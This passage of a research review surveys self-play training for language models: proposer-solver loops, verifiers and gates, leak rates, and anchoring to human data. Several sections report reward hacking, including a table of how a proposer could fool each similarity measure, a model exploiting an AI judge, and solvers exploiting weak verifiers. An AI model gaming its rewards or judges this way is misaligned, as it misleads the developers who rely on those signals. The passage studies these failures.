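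R-Quest has a frozen copy of the original model compare each question with eight others from the same batch. If any of the eight is of the same type, the proposer earns no difficulty reward for that question. A question passes this check about 43 per cent of the time if its type makes up 10 per cent of the batch, but only 6 per cent of the time if its type makes up 30 per cent. R-Quest also trains the solver to reject questions that are ambiguous, contradictory or missing information.

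Li, Huang and colleagues continued the comparison between R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds, the longest of these runs. By the end, R-Zero was 11.6 points below the untrained model, while R-Quest was 5.8 above it and at its highest score so far. The 17-point gap is far larger than any difference in the table. But R-Quest's solver first trained on questions that a stronger model had checked, so R-Quest's success can't be credited to variety alone. R-Quest also has no memory of earlier rounds, which suggests that a proposer can avoid collapse for ten rounds without that memory.

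The real decline in Wang, Li and colleagues' run of R-Zero began only at round 9, so a test of four or five rounds can end too early to show whether a method prevents such a decline.

### How a proposer could fool each measure

Once similarity affects the reward, the proposer earns more by writing questions that the similarity measure scores as different. The table lists repeats that each measure could miss.

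| Comparison | Repeats it could miss |
|---|---|
| Shared wording (R-Zero) | The same problem with a new story |
| Embedded programs (R-Diverse) | A familiar problem with pointless extra steps |
| Solver's internal representation (OCNR) | A familiar problem in a form that the solver represents differently |
| Fixed clusters (Prism) | Near-copies within a rarely used cluster |
| Judgements by a model (R-Quest) | Problems from earlier batches, or changes that the judge mistakes for a new type |

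R-Diverse's translation step can also let an unanswerable question pass as a new skill, because its instructions tell the coding model to assume the most likely meaning of a flawed question and write a program for that. Mishra acknowledges that using the same embeddings to define Prism's reward and measure its success is a problem for the evidence.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such measures on solutions rather than generated problems. Word overlap and embeddings often disagreed with people about whether two correct solutions used the same approach. A change as small as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 could make the measures rate two solutions with the same approach as less similar than two with different approaches.

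The study then examined three training methods that reward variety in wording, equations or embeddings. Before reinforcement learning, sixteen correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model covered an average of 1.96 approaches. That average fell to 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning and to between 1.51 and 1.57 after training with the variety rewards. On a 3-billion-parameter model, two of the three methods did slightly better than ordinary training.

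A language model judged approaches much better, agreeing with the human labels 85 per cent of the time. But when Lee and colleagues used its judgements as a reward, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding new approaches. R-Quest uses a much smaller model as its judge and could have the same problem in a longer run.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) is a possible counterexample to the general pattern. Its self-generated optimization problems were more varied than a sample from an existing dataset. But the comparison used only single words and word pairs, so it could not detect the same exercise repeated in three different settings.

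### Variety without quality

A hundred random strings with no words in common get the highest possible Vendi score, 100, when similarity is measured by shared words, but a model would learn nothing from them. Dineen and colleagues came close to generating random text when they raised the proposer's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. At temperatures of 1.5 and above, the proposer could not write enough valid questions to fill a batch, and the loop broke down in the first round.

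Milder pressure toward variety can also lower scores. When Mishra raised the weight on coverage from 5 to 8, accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 81.0 to 78.8 per cent, below R-Zero's. Vocabulary dropout lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4 when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

Dropout also made the proposer's own answers less reliable. In the last round with the larger model, 32 per cent were correct, compared with 38 per cent without dropout. But more of the questions were suitably difficult, and among those, the number with correct answers rose from 163 to 325. To separate the effect of variety from that of errors, Dineen and colleagues had another model check the answers, kept only the questions it confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3 when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2 when trained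 on the ordinary ones, so the added variety seems to have helped once the errors were removed.

Variety may not explain all of the gain in the original loop. Dineen and colleagues also tried two methods that limit how far the proposer's entropy falls. With these methods, four simple features of the questions stayed within 2 per cent of their values under ordinary R-Zero, but the larger solver's average score still rose by about two points.

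Invalid questions are a separate cause of decline. In R-Zero, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth, and the gate lowered it further, to 27.6 per cent of the data it kept. Li, Huang and colleagues had a stronger model repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, changing their subject and difficulty as little as possible. A solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the original.

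## Where must outside information enter the loop?

Li, Huang and colleagues brought outside knowledge into the loop when they had a stronger model repair R-Zero's invalid questions. Outside information can enter at four points: what the proposer reads, which tasks the gate admits, how the verifier grades answers, and what the proposer's reward measures. These points are easy to confuse because one Python interpreter often serves several of them. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter rejects faulty programs and supplies the correct answers, which determine the pass rate used to set the proposer's reward.

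Other systems take outside information from documents or real problems. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes questions about documents that the solver cannot see. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) shows the proposer real programming problems that the solver has failed. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, which rewards the proposer when its questions make the solver better at real problems.

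| System | What the proposer reads | Gate | Source of the correct answer | What the proposer's reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Nothing from outside | Agreement among the solver's answers | The solver's majority answer | Agreement among the solver's answers |
| Absolute Zero | Its own earlier exercises | Python | Python | Pass rate |
| SPICE | Documents | Format check | The document | Pass rate |
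| GASP | Unsolved real problems | Python, pass rate and novelty | Python | Pass rate |
| SOAR | Nothing from outside | Format check | The proposer | Gains on real problems |

### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues varied three of these four points separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs and predict their output. Each run combined three settings:

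- **Gate.** When it is on, it admits only programs that pass the two-run Python check. When it is off, every response that the system can parse gets in.
- **Solver's reward.** Each answer earns reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for matching the solver's other answers.
- **Proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The reference answer is either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself claims for its program.

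They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one output, and the model's original training did not include the language. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Reference for the proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
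| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Interpreter | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps training stable whatever the reward, and that none of the rewards they tested can do so without one.

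Pu and colleagues also found that checking the proposer's tasks with the interpreter can make things worse. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver reached its false consensus in fewer steps. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and suggest that a checked proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that answers agreed most easily on ambiguous programs. In the small language, the run with the checked proposer also ended at 38 per cent and the run with the unchecked one at 18, so checking did not lead to a worse result there.

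### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

The gate is itself an outside check, since it runs every program in Python. The self-agreeing solver that reached 67 per cent trained without correct answers from the interpreter, but only on programs that the interpreter had passed. The experiment therefore compares different places where outside information can enter the loop, and every successful run used at least one of them. R-Zero also has a gate, but it only counts the solver's own votes, and R-Zero still declined.

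The solvers graded by the interpreter collapsed in Python partly because their answer key was faulty. When a program turns a set of words into a list, the order can change each time Python starts. The interpreter records one order as correct, so a solver that predicts another possible order gets no reward. Pu and colleagues say that such programs filled the training data and made the reward uninformative. That would explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14 per cent to almost zero.

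In the small language, where this fault cannot occur, solvers without a gate stayed near their starting level when graded by the interpreter but fell far below it when rewarded for agreement. The solver's reward therefore determined whether an ungated loop collapsed there. The gate's benefit to solvers graded by the interpreter is less clear. The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 58 per cent of one ungated run is hard to distinguish from the 60 to 63 per cent of the gated runs.

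The proposer's reward also increased the need for the gate. The reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, so it was highest for tasks the solver never got right, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks. A program with random output therefore earned the proposer nearly the maximum, and only the gate kept it out. The proposer that supplied its own reference answers could earn full reward by giving a wrong answer, because the solver's correct prediction then counted as a failure. Pu and colleagues did not test a proposer that earns nothing for unsolvable tasks, which might have written fewer random programs.

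A system can also make the validity check part of the proposer's reward. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) excludes tasks that fail the check from the solver's training and gives the proposer no reward for them, which discourages the proposer from writing such tasks.

The results support a narrower claim than Pu and colleagues make. If a proposer can write tasks that have no definite answer, the system has to remove them before grading, because even an honest verifier can't grade them properly. Where every task has a definite answer, grading matters more than filtering the tasks.

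### How much can a gate let through?

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate so that it always admitted valid programs and admitted each invalid one with some probability, called the leak rate. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer supplied its own reference answers.

At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 16 to 44 points. Accuracy on test problems hardly changed, at 66.8 per cent compared with 67.4 without a leak. It was still 65.1 per cent at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but fell to 0.4 per cent at a leak rate of 40 per cent.

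A broader average that included other kinds of task hid this collapse. At a leak rate of 40 per cent, the average was 32.9, slightly above its starting level of 31.3. It fell below that level only at 70 per cent, so a developer who watched only this average would have noticed the problem late.

The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on the proposer as well as the gate's leak rate, so the same gate gives less protection as the proposer gets worse. Suppose the proposer writes 100 programs and the gate admits 40 per cent of the invalid ones. If 20 programs are invalid, 8 of them get in with the 80 valid ones, and 9 per cent of the admitted tasks are bad. If 80 are invalid, 32 get in with the 20 valid ones, and 62 per cent are bad.

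Waiting before loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5 per cent. This run kept up with the strictly gated one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent for the strictly gated run. It also did much worse than the run with the same leak from the start, which suggests that individual runs vary considerably, but the results have no error bars to show how much.

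Even with the strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. In the run where the interpreter checked everything, it learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs entered the training data, and leak rates of up to 20 per cent did not increase this share. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer, which had stopped finding new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

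### When the verifier makes mistakes

Gates are not the only checks that can fail. Unit tests miss bugs, and answer checkers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how much of this a model can tolerate when its problems come from a fixed set. They summarize the verifier in one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

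If b is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, it changes over time as

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.4. The model learns more slowly than with a perfect verifier but, in theory, ends up equally accurate. If the verifier accepts 40 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and training makes the model worse.

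Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and the results changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. For a given J, accepting wrong answers often did more damage than rejecting right ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a larger model on 374 fixed programming problems, each with three unit tests. With a set probability q, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. Reversing the results also reverses the advantages, so the average advantage is

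(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A

where A is the correct advantage. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the average update still points the right way at 60 per cent of its normal strength.

The untrained model scored 48.7 per cent, and training with correct results raised this to 89.0. The score stayed within 1 point of 89.0 with error rates of up to 20 per cent, was 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and dropped substantially at 40 per cent and above. These estimates are uncertain. At an error rate of 20 per cent, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

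Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but the solver can learn a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The solver's best score was 90.0 per cent with real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had a single run, and the two differed in how often they were wrong and in the kinds of mistake they made.

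Pu and colleagues argue that self-play tolerates less noise than training on fixed tasks. Their gate accepts every valid program, so at a leak rate of 40 per cent its J is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The fixed-task theory predicts learning at that level, but their solver collapsed. They suggest that bad tasks also lead the proposer to write more bad tasks.

This is plausible, but the comparison mixes two kinds of error. The J in the theory describes how a verifier grades answers, while the 0.6 describes which tasks a gate lets in. The solver in the leak experiment was also rewarded for agreement rather than correct answers. A fairer test would keep the self-play loop's strict gate and interpreter grading but randomly reverse some of the grades.

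*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that if a solver learns to exploit a weak verifier, its pass rates become misleading, and so does any curriculum based on them. The paper's system uses formal verification instead of unit tests, so a program must provably meet its specification.

### Questions about hidden documents

A Python interpreter can't check a history question, but a document may contain the answer. In SPICE, one model plays both roles, and only the proposer sees the document:

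1. The system picks a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.
2. The proposer writes a question about the passage and takes the answer from it. The question can be multiple-choice or open.
3. The solver answers eight times without seeing the passage.
4. A program compares each answer with the proposer's.
5. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns the most when half of them are correct.

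For a pass rate p, the proposer's reward is

r = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This is 1 when p is one half, 0.82 when it is one quarter, and 0.04 when it is 0 or 1.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. A later question described another planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver had to find the distance to the star. This required working out a ratio, although the answer was still a number from the passage.

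Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with other methods on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
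| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first on all four models, even against a baseline that used questions from a much larger proposer. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, it scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

The proposer's reward made about as much difference as the documents. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's reward, which favours the hardest solvable questions, the average was also 40.7. With R-Zero's reward, it was 43.6. The documents seem to have helped only when the reward also favoured suitable questions, although none of these scores has an error bar.

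The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4 on the mathematics tests and 29.8 on the others. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

A question can be poor even when a document supplies its answer. The proposer may misread the passage or leave out a detail that the solver needs, and SPICE's gate checks only the format. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks in which of four years a village hall opened. A solver that has never heard of the village guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and with eight attempts this gives the proposer an average reward of 0.68. The answer is true, but training on the question teaches the solver at most one obscure fact.

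### Real problems as goals

A difficult question with a correct answer may still have little to do with what the developer wants the model to learn. GASP gives the proposer goals to work towards. Jana and colleagues started with 601 real programming problems and kept 146 that their 7-billion-parameter model could not solve in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning on real problems. One round works as follows:

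1. The proposer reads one of these goals and writes an easier problem, which Jana and colleagues call a lemma. It passes the gate if the solver's pass rate is between 30 and 70 per cent.
2. The proposer reads the lemma, but not the goal, and writes a harder problem, called a lift. The pass rate now has to be between 10 and 50 per cent.
3. The solver trains on both problems, with Python checking its answers.

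The proposer loses half a point for each task outside these ranges, so proposing an impossible task scores worse than proposing none. The gate also rejects programs that fail Python's checks and problems too similar to earlier ones.

One goal is to find the most cells that a man in iron armour can reach from any starting point on a grid, if he cannot move when he stands next to a magnet. The lemma was to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift was the same problem with diagonal connections allowed.

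The table shows results on 216 newer problems. The first column of scores gives the success rate for a single attempt, and the second gives the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

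With 20 attempts per problem, GASP solves about five or six more of the 216 problems than Absolute Zero. Jana and colleagues used the same problems to choose the best saved version from each GASP run, which probably inflates GASP's result. The Absolute Zero figure comes from one published model.

In a simpler version, the proposer saw the goal and wrote a single hard problem. This version solved 33.4 per cent of the test problems in 20 attempts, almost as many as the full method. Most of the benefit on this test therefore seems to come from showing the proposer real problems. Target problems also brought most of the benefit in Self-Guided Self-Play.

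The intermediate step made more difference to the goals themselves. Across three runs, the full method solved 11 of the 146 goals, compared with 2 for the simpler version and none for the published Absolute Zero model. A goal counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in any test of the model. The model often failed the same goal at the next test, so it had not learned to solve these problems reliably.

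GASP never checks whether a lemma helps with its goal. Jana and colleagues report that the proposer often reused the story of the original problem without its main idea, or made a problem harder just by adding constraints.

### Rewarding measured gains

SOAR tests directly whether questions help. Sundaram and colleagues collected competition problems that a 3-billion-parameter model failed in all of 128 attempts. They used half of them for training and kept the other half for the final test. The proposer and solver start as copies of this model, and each update of the proposer works as follows:

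1. Without seeing the real problems, the proposer writes four sets of 64 questions, with answers.
2. Four copies of the solver train briefly on each set, for ten steps.
3. All 16 copies attempt 64 of the real training problems.
4. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy over the solver's starting level.
5. The copies are discarded unless the average gain over the last three updates exceeds 1 percentage point. In that case, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new starting solver.

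One percentage point on 64 problems is less than one extra correct answer, so the reward is a very weak signal. Training several copies on each set makes the reward less noisy.

Sundaram and colleagues evaluated the questions by training new solvers on them together with the hard real problems. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems from two collections, MATH and HARP, solved at least once in 32 attempts. The comparison proposer was trained with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward.

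| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Plus all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

SOAR's questions roughly doubled the score on MATH, and on HARP they did slightly better than 128 real problems. Making four times as many attempts per problem, without new questions, raised the MATH score only to 12.4 per cent. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations on MATH of 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the proposers rewarded for difficulty. Part of the 7.5 comes from one of those three proposers, whose questions led to little or no progress.

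Difficulty rewards also made the questions less varied. Training the proposer for difficulty lowered its questions' Vendi score from 34.9 to 10.8, while questions from SOAR's trained proposers scored 32.0 and 34.7. SOAR does not explicitly reward variety, but 64 near-identical questions are unlikely to help much with a wide range of problems.

According to checks by a stronger model, only 33 per cent of SOAR's questions had a correct answer, compared with 55 per cent of those from the proposer rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a clear, useful question matters more than a correct answer when a solver is stuck.

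This seems to contradict the evidence on self-agreement, where wrong answers ruined the solver. The results probably differ because a wrong majority answer is the one the solver gives most often, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. A proposer's arithmetic error may instead produce an answer the solver hardly ever gives, in which case all its attempts fail and the update is close to zero. SOAR also lowers the reward for any set of questions that makes the solver worse at the real problems.

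The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, even with a small model and at most 200 updates. *CompassPlay* uses a related method that rewards the proposer for where a task moves the solver, but it relies on Python or Lean to check the answers.

### When no program can check the answer

Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research on language models and found that most of it deals with tasks that a program can check. Essays, advice and scientific hypotheses have no equivalent of the Python interpreter, and the outside information available at each of the four entry points is weaker.

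Reading material is the easiest outside information to supply. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and measured their variety using the Vendi score. Without examples, the two most varied sets scored 12.0 and 11.1. When the prompts drew on a collection of 175 existing instructions, the score rose to 29.1. Reading material makes the tasks more varied but doesn't help grade the responses.

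Documents can supply answers in subjects such as history or law, as long as the answer is short and stated in the text, but they cannot show which of two essays is better.

SOAR needs trusted grades for the real tasks but not for the generated ones. For mathematics, this means a set of problems with known answers. For essays, people would have to grade 1,024 essays, from 16 solvers writing on 64 tasks each, for every update of the proposer. In practice a language model would have to do the grading, so the proposer's reward would depend on that model's judgement.

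How far a developer can trust such a judge depends partly on its instructions. Yu and colleagues took 150 examples from an existing benchmark in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge choosing between two responses. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, chose correctly 50 per cent of the time without a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), no better than guessing, and 84 per cent of the time with one. Two reward models built for this kind of judgement improved from 47 and 43 per cent to 65 per cent with a rubric.

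A rubric is another form of outside information, and someone has to write it. In self-play, the proposer would keep inventing tasks that need new rubrics. If the model wrote those too, its misconceptions could enter the criteria. The solver would also be training to satisfy the judge, so it might find weaknesses in the judge that a fixed set of 150 examples does not reveal.

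## Does tying the model to human data or to an earlier version of itself prevent drift?

Anchoring keeps a model close to a fixed reference, such as human data or its own starting point, whereas a judge or rubric checks the model's output after it is produced. Anchoring is most clearly needed in cooperative tasks, where two agents can earn full reward using conventions that nobody else shares.

Suppose one agent sees a red, blue, green, yellow or white card and says one of those five colour words, and its partner has to pick the matching card. Using the words with their English meanings solves the task, and all 120 possible one-to-one codes earn the same reward. If two pairs train separately and each settles on a random code, a speaker from one pair and a listener from the other will on average agree on one colour in five.

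In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained agents on a similar game with coloured shapes. Without exposure to an existing language, the best pair chose the right object 99 per cent of the time, but a word's meaning depended on which agent used it. An agent that practised with a simulated speaker of a fixed language learned that language's vocabulary, and self-play helped it use the same words as both speaker and listener.

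### Negotiators and translators

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each agent has private values for the items, and a deal is worth up to 10 points, while no deal is worth nothing. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised with reinforcement learning. When the researchers updated both agents during this second stage, the language diverged from human English, which they report in one sentence without examples or measurements. They then kept one agent fixed as a copy of the imitation model and made one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

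The agents could still talk with people, but they had adapted to the frozen partner model. Reinforcement learning raised their average score against that model from 5.4 to 7.1, while their average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen model, but people often walked away without a deal.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) measured the drift in a translation game. One agent translates French into English, a second translates that English into German, and only the German earns reward. Their method, seeded iterated learning, repeats four steps:

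1. Copy the current agents, called students, to make two teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the translation task for a fixed number of steps.
3. Train the English-writing student to imitate its teacher's English, again for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the German-writing student to understand the new English.

The idea is that a student with little practice picks up regular patterns more easily than odd private ones. The method uses human translations only to train the first students. The main alternative keeps human translations in the training throughout:

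loss = task loss + α × loss on human translations

The table shows changes in BLEU, which here measures overlap with a human translation.

| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| English-writing agent frozen | +5.3 | No change |
| Human translations, α = 0.1 | +11.8 | Drifted |
| Human translations, α = 5 | +9.0 | Did not drift |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Did not drift |

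Using human data to keep the English stable reduced the improvement in German, and freezing the first agent reduced it by more than half. Seeded iterated learning avoided this trade-off, but when Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went on with ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate immediately.

A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), found a weakness in each method. When training included human translations, the English held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A larger α only delayed this. As the English collapsed, the task and the human data began to push the model in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the general text they used as human data and the image captions in the task. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its agents gave human translations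 a lower probability. Training the teachers, but not the students, on human data prevented the late collapse and gave the best English of any method.

### Partners who have never met

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, discourage private conventions without human data by using the symmetries of the game. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if their choices match. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents trained separately and then paired will usually have settled on different ones, so they earn an average of 0.11. The two strangers should both pick the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can identify without agreeing on labels.

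Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers, so a convention such as "always take the third" no longer works in training.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They shuffled the card colours separately for each player. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.0 with the partner they had trained with but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards they could play.

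Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. Other-play therefore helped with human partners even though the agent had never seen human play.

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and removing them may still leave several incompatible conventions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play cannot consistently choose among solutions that tie for the highest score. They add a tie-breaking rule, but point out that strangers cannot agree on an arbitrary rule.

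### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all of them give their orders at the same time. An attack often needs another player's support, and the supporting order has to match the attack exactly. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages, so allies have to guess each other's plans. If player i holds Cᵢ centres when a game ends in a draw, the score is

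Cᵢ² / (C₁² + … + C₇²)

Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without human data. DORA and SearchBot, an agent built from human games, each did badly among players with different habits. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged a score of 11.0 per cent, and one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1 per cent. Two separately trained versions of DORA were also incompatible, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when each played alone among six copies of the other.

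The same group added a human anchor the following year. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model τ to imitate human moves and then kept it fixed. Each player i maximizes

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where u is the expected score against the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, D is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of the anchor. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and Q(a) is the expected score after move a, the best policy is

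π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent. If the two moves are equally good, the agent keeps the human proportions whatever λ is. The penalty therefore makes the agent follow the human convention when several are equally good, without lowering its score. If B is better by 2 percentage points of score, the agent chooses it 12 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, 45 per cent when λ is 0.01, and almost always when λ is 0.001.

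The finished agents, called Diplodocus, model the other players as having a range of λ values, so that some stay close to human habits and others mostly maximize their score. The agents themselves play with a λ of 0.0001 after the first turn. They can therefore predict human-like moves from others without copying human mistakes.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The table shows the four agents' results, with ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

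| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger anchor in training) | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker anchor in training) | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Agent trained to beat the imitation model | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error. The tournament was too small to show a reliable difference between Diplodocus and the third agent or the best human players.

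Starting self-play from a model of human play did not prevent drift by itself. In games among many different agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. An agent that began with the imitation model and then trained by self-play, without a penalty for departing from that model, scored 15 per cent, hardly more than DORA's 13. During training, the agents without this penalty became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate.

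### What a KL penalty limits in a language model

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight β ties a language model to a reference model, the best policy cannot make any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was in the reference. With a fixed reference, this limit holds however long training lasts. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after every round, the limit after n rounds is e^(n/β).

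Suppose β is 1 and a bad habit appears in 1 per cent of a model's responses. A flawed reward gives 1 to responses with the habit and 0 to all others. With a fixed reference, the best policy shows the habit in 2.7 per cent of responses. With a reference that resets each round, the share can reach 60 per cent after five rounds and over 99 per cent after ten, although no single round moves the model far. In practice, as with majority voting, β is usually too small for even a fixed reference to prevent the change.

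The penalty also hardly registers the loss of rare behaviour. If a model stops giving a kind of response that used to make up 1 per cent of its output, and its other responses keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is

log₂(1 / 0.99) = 0.0145 bits

The divergence of the old model from the new one is infinite, because the old model still produces responses that the new one never gives. Training on human text works in the same direction, since it penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the text. Replaying human data can therefore protect rare content that a KL penalty would let disappear, if the data contains it.

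### Adding a few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human questions to R-Zero's loop. Its method, R-Few, uses 1 or 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600). Each prompt to the proposer for a new question includes zero to five of these as examples. The solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

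The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner (all 232,000 questions) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

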